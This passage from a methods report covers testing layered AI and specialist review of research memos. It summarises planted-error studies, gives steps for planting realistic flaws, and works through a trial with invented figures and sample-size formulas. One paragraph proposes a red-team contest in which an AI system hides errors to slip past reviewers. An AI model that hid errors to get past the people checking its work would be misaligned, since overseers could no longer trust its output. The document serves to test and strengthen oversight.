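Newer models do much better. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) planted errors that broke a paper's main claims and asked models to list the ten most suspicious passages. GPT-5, the best of five models, included the right passage 39% of the time. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026), the best system caught 72% of planted errors overall and 70% of errors in reasoning, such as circular arguments and missing cases. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers. The best systems caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 81% of those in machine learning papers.

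Some of the improvement comes from better instructions. Zubeldia and colleagues gave the coding agent Claude Code either a one-sentence request for a referee report or a long list of checks. With the list, the share of planted errors it caught rose from 29% to 61% in astrophysics and from 34% to 73% in machine learning. With the one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 still caught about 60% in both fields, while Gemini 3.1 Pro caught about 12%. Newer models can report planted errors in an ordinary review, but how many they catch varies widely by model. Many of these errors, such as percentages that added up to more than 100, were also easier to pin down than a broken link in an argument.

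In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested a skill closer to memo review, with automated alignment research in mind. They made 1,858 pairs, each containing an experiment from a published paper and a copy with one flaw added to its method. The edit typically changed 2% of the text. Claude Opus 5 saw each pair in both orders and picked the sound version both times for 78% of pairs, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

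When Opus 5 scored each proposal separately, it gave the sound version the higher score only 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This figure is more relevant because a memo reviewer has no sound version to compare against. The set is harder than average because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that several models found easy. In many of the model's mistakes that they examined, it noticed the problem but excused it, for instance because the flawed method was standard practice or was described in more detail.

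Omissions are especially hard to catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the paper reported every measure. The unstated assumption in the ten-study memo is also an omission.

Pooling also helped in Nguyen and colleagues' study, where six models together caught 83%. This supports keeping every reviewer's objections. But neither study counted false alarms among the pooled comments. Litvak's best system alone made 512 comments on ten papers, which somebody would have to sort through.

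### Making a planted error realistic

A flaw in a conceptual memo should leave the text fluent and each study correctly described, while the conclusion no longer follows. A developer could plant one as follows:

1. **Start with a sound memo that nobody has published.** Xi and colleagues chose peer-reviewed papers because a reviewer who found a genuine flaw instead of the planted one would lose marks unfairly. They also chose recent papers so that models were less likely to remember the original.
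2. **Change the reasoning and everything that follows from it.** In the running example, the sound version would state the assumption of a stable character, allow a 10% chance that it is false and estimate the risk at 2.5%. The person planting the error deletes the assumption and changes the estimate to 0.02% throughout.
3. **Rewrite the sound memos too.** If only the flawed memos show signs of editing, reviewers can spot them without following the argument. Harmless edits like those of Dycke and Gurevych prevent this.
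4. **Have two specialists check the flaw.** They first judge the memo without knowing what changed, then see the edit and decide whether it really undermines the conclusion. The developer drops any memo on which they disagree.
5. **Count a catch only if the reviewer names the flaw.** A reviewer who wrongly flags 10% of sound memos would also flag about four of 40 flawed ones for unrelated reasons.

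The planted errors should include several kinds of flaw, such as evidence counted twice, a term that changes meaning partway through, and a conclusion broader than its evidence. People should write some of these errors, because Nguyen and colleagues warn that errors written by models may be the kind that models notice.

The specialists' check is important because some planted errors are not real errors. Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of their items were valid. Of the checked items that all three of their strongest models missed, only 66% were valid. If 86% of 40 planted flaws were valid, about six would not be real, and a reviewer who caught every real flaw would score only 85%.

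### Why success may not carry over

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested the same review system on planted errors and real ones. The system caught more than 70% of planted contradictions in papers' main claims. For papers that their authors had withdrawn because of a mistake, it identified the mistake 16% of the time, or 26% if a similar concern counted. The comparison is uneven because the planted errors were in AI papers, the withdrawn papers were mostly in mathematics and physics, and the withdrawal notes were sometimes vague. But planted errors may also be easier to catch. When people checked 50 of them, 34% did not fit well with the neighbouring sentences.

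The measured catch rate also depends on the mix of planted errors. Suppose a procedure catches 90% of miscalculations and 30% of hidden assumptions. A test with equal numbers of each gives a catch rate of 60%. If four-fifths of the flaws in real memos are hidden assumptions and the rest are miscalculations, the procedure catches only 42% of them. Litvak points out that nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers.

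The deeper problem is that somebody has to think of an error before planting it. If everyone in the field shares a false assumption, the people planting errors will overlook it for the same reason reviewers do. A high score is therefore little evidence that the procedure catches errors nobody has thought of, though a developer can get some indirect evidence.

The developer can keep some kinds of flaw secret from the people who design the procedure and write its prompts. If the catch rate is 75% for familiar kinds and 45% for secret ones, the developer should expect a rate below 45% for kinds that nobody has imagined. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a contest in which a red team has an AI system hide errors in a collection of research papers and a blue team tries to find them. The red team can keep the methods that get errors past the blue team, which imitates how training favours errors that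 reviewers miss.

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using finished research that is newer than a model's training data, much like the settled disputes in the qualification test. For example, a memo from September 2026 might have relied on the 3SUM hypothesis to conclude that a problem was hard, a month before the hypothesis was refuted. A reviewer who doesn't know about the refutation need not predict it, but should say that the conclusion depends on the 3SUM hypothesis. Such cases include surprises that no test designer invented, but there are few of them.

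### A worked trial

The figures in this trial are invented. A developer puts 200 memos through layered review, 40 of which have planted flaws. Flagging a memo means refusing to pass it because of a flaw. The coordinator sends every memo that passes with a dissent to tier 2, which sustains the appeal if it agrees with the dissent.

| | Flawed memos (40) | Sound memos (160) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by tier 1 | 24 (60%) | 16 (10%) |
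| Passed with a dissent and appealed | 10 | 32 |
| Appeals sustained | 6 | 4 |
| Flagged in the end | 30 (75%) | 20 (12.5%) |

The catch rate rises from 60% to 75%, wrong flags rise from 10% to 12.5%, and tier 2 has to hear 42 appeals. The share of passed memos that are flawed falls from 10% to 6.7%. Of the ten flaws that remain, six never drew a dissent and four drew one that tier 2 rejected, so better appeals could fix only those four.

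A higher catch rate alone is weak evidence that appeals help, because appeals in this trial can only add flags, and flagging every memo would catch every flaw. But passed memos with a dissent were more likely to be flawed, at about 24% compared with 5% of those without one. If the developer had instead flagged ten passed memos at random, it would have caught about one flaw and flagged nine sound memos. A harder comparison would be to make tier 1 stricter until it also wrongly flagged 12.5% of sound memos, and count the flaws it caught without appeals.

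At 16 hours each, the appeals take 672 hours, or 112 hours for each additional flaw caught. They are worthwhile if an undetected flaw wastes 400 hours, because catching six saves 2,400 hours, but not if it wastes only four.

### How many memos a trial needs

Forty flawed memos are too few to measure these rates well. Catching 30 of the 40 is compatible with a true catch rate of about 60% to 86%, and catching 24 is compatible with a rate of about 45% to 74%.

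Suppose a developer wants to compare two procedures with true catch rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, using different memos for each. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each procedure needs about this many flawed memos:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With rates of 60% and 75%, each procedure needs 7.85 × 0.4275 / 0.0225, or about 150, flawed memos. If a fifth of the memos are flawed, each procedure needs 750 memos in total.

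Using the same memos for both procedures usually requires fewer, because some flaws are easy for both to catch and others are hard for both. Only the memos on which they differ help to separate them. Let *b* be the share of flawed memos that only the better procedure catches and *c* the share that only the worse one catches. The number becomes:

n = 7.85 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

If *b* is 20% and *c* is 5%, about 80 flawed memos are enough, or 400 memos in total. If the two procedures' catches are unrelated, *b* is 30% and *c* is 15%, and the number of flawed memos needed goes back to about 150. Models can review the same memo for several procedures in fresh sessions, but human specialists would remember the memo, so each procedure needs its own specialists.

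### What to compare it with

The test should compare layered review with simpler arrangements that use the same resources. In the worked trial, each memo uses an average of $60 of computing at tier 1 and 3.4 hours of specialists' time at tier 2, so every arrangement should get the same amount of both. Otherwise, layered review might do better only because it had more human help.

| Arm | How it uses the money and time |
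|---|---|
| One strong reviewer | One specialist spends 3.4 hours on each memo, with help from the best model |
| Majority vote | Three specialists, each with a different model, spend just over an hour on each memo and vote without conferring |
| Layered review | Three models review every memo, and specialists spend 16 hours on each appealed memo |
| Debate | Two models argue about the memo, and three specialists spend just over an hour on it and give separate verdicts |

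Layered review could do worse than the other arms because its specialists see only the memos with a dissent, while specialists in the other arms see every memo. It relies on dissents to direct specialists to the flawed memos, so it fails if most flaws pass tier 1 without an objection. If a developer adds random samples or other triggers to the trial, it has to count the extra review they require.

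Each arm also needs equally careful prompts. Zubeldia and colleagues found that, in astrophysics, their multi-agent system beat the best single model by nine percentage points. With a more concise version of the long prompt, that model came within two points. They also note that their system made more calls and used models from three companies, so its lead may not come from its design.

All arms should rate the probability that each memo is flawed, so that the developer can compare their catch rates at the same rate of wrong flags. Whoever scores the results should not know which arm produced them. This trial tests only the first two tiers, because planted errors can't show whether tier 3 accepts the right amount of risk or whether revisits catch changes years later.

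### Signs of failure in use

A procedure that passes the trial can still deteriorate. The coordinator should check the records for five patterns, each of which has more than one possible cause.

| Sign | What it may mean | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Dissents never change anything | The objections are trivial, or nobody acts on them | Whether evidence later supported any of the dissents |
| Tier 2 almost never reverses tier 1 | Tier 1 is very good, tier 2 defers to it, or both miss the same flaws | Whether tier 2 catches planted errors that tier 1 passed |
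| Tier 2 reverses about half of appeals | Its decisions are close to random, tier 1 is poor, or only strong appeals reach it | Whether a second panel reaches the same decisions on the same appeals |
| Dissents repeat one another | Reviewers share a model or prompt, or they have learned a stock objection | Whether the objections differ between flawed and sound memos |
| All appeals come from one source | Other people don't know they can appeal, lack time or fear the consequences | Whether random samples contain problems that staff knew about but did not report |

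Zubeldia and colleagues used three models to decide whether each review had caught a planted error, then had one of the three recheck uncertain cases with access to the full paper. The recheck changed only 2.7% of all verdicts. They took this as a sign of consistency, but the model doing the recheck may have repeated its own mistakes.

The trial also provides a baseline for these patterns. In the invented figures, tier 2 sustained 10 of 42 appeals, or 24%. If that rate held in use, a run of 12 appeals with none sustained would happen only about 4% of the time, so such a run would be a good reason to investigate.

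The developer can keep the test going by adding a few planted memos to the normal workload each month. Five a month gives 60 a year, enough to notice a large fall in the catch rate. Reviewers should know that planted memos exist but not which ones they are. The coordinator should arrange for each one to be held automatically if it passes review, so that nobody cites it or uses it to make a decision.
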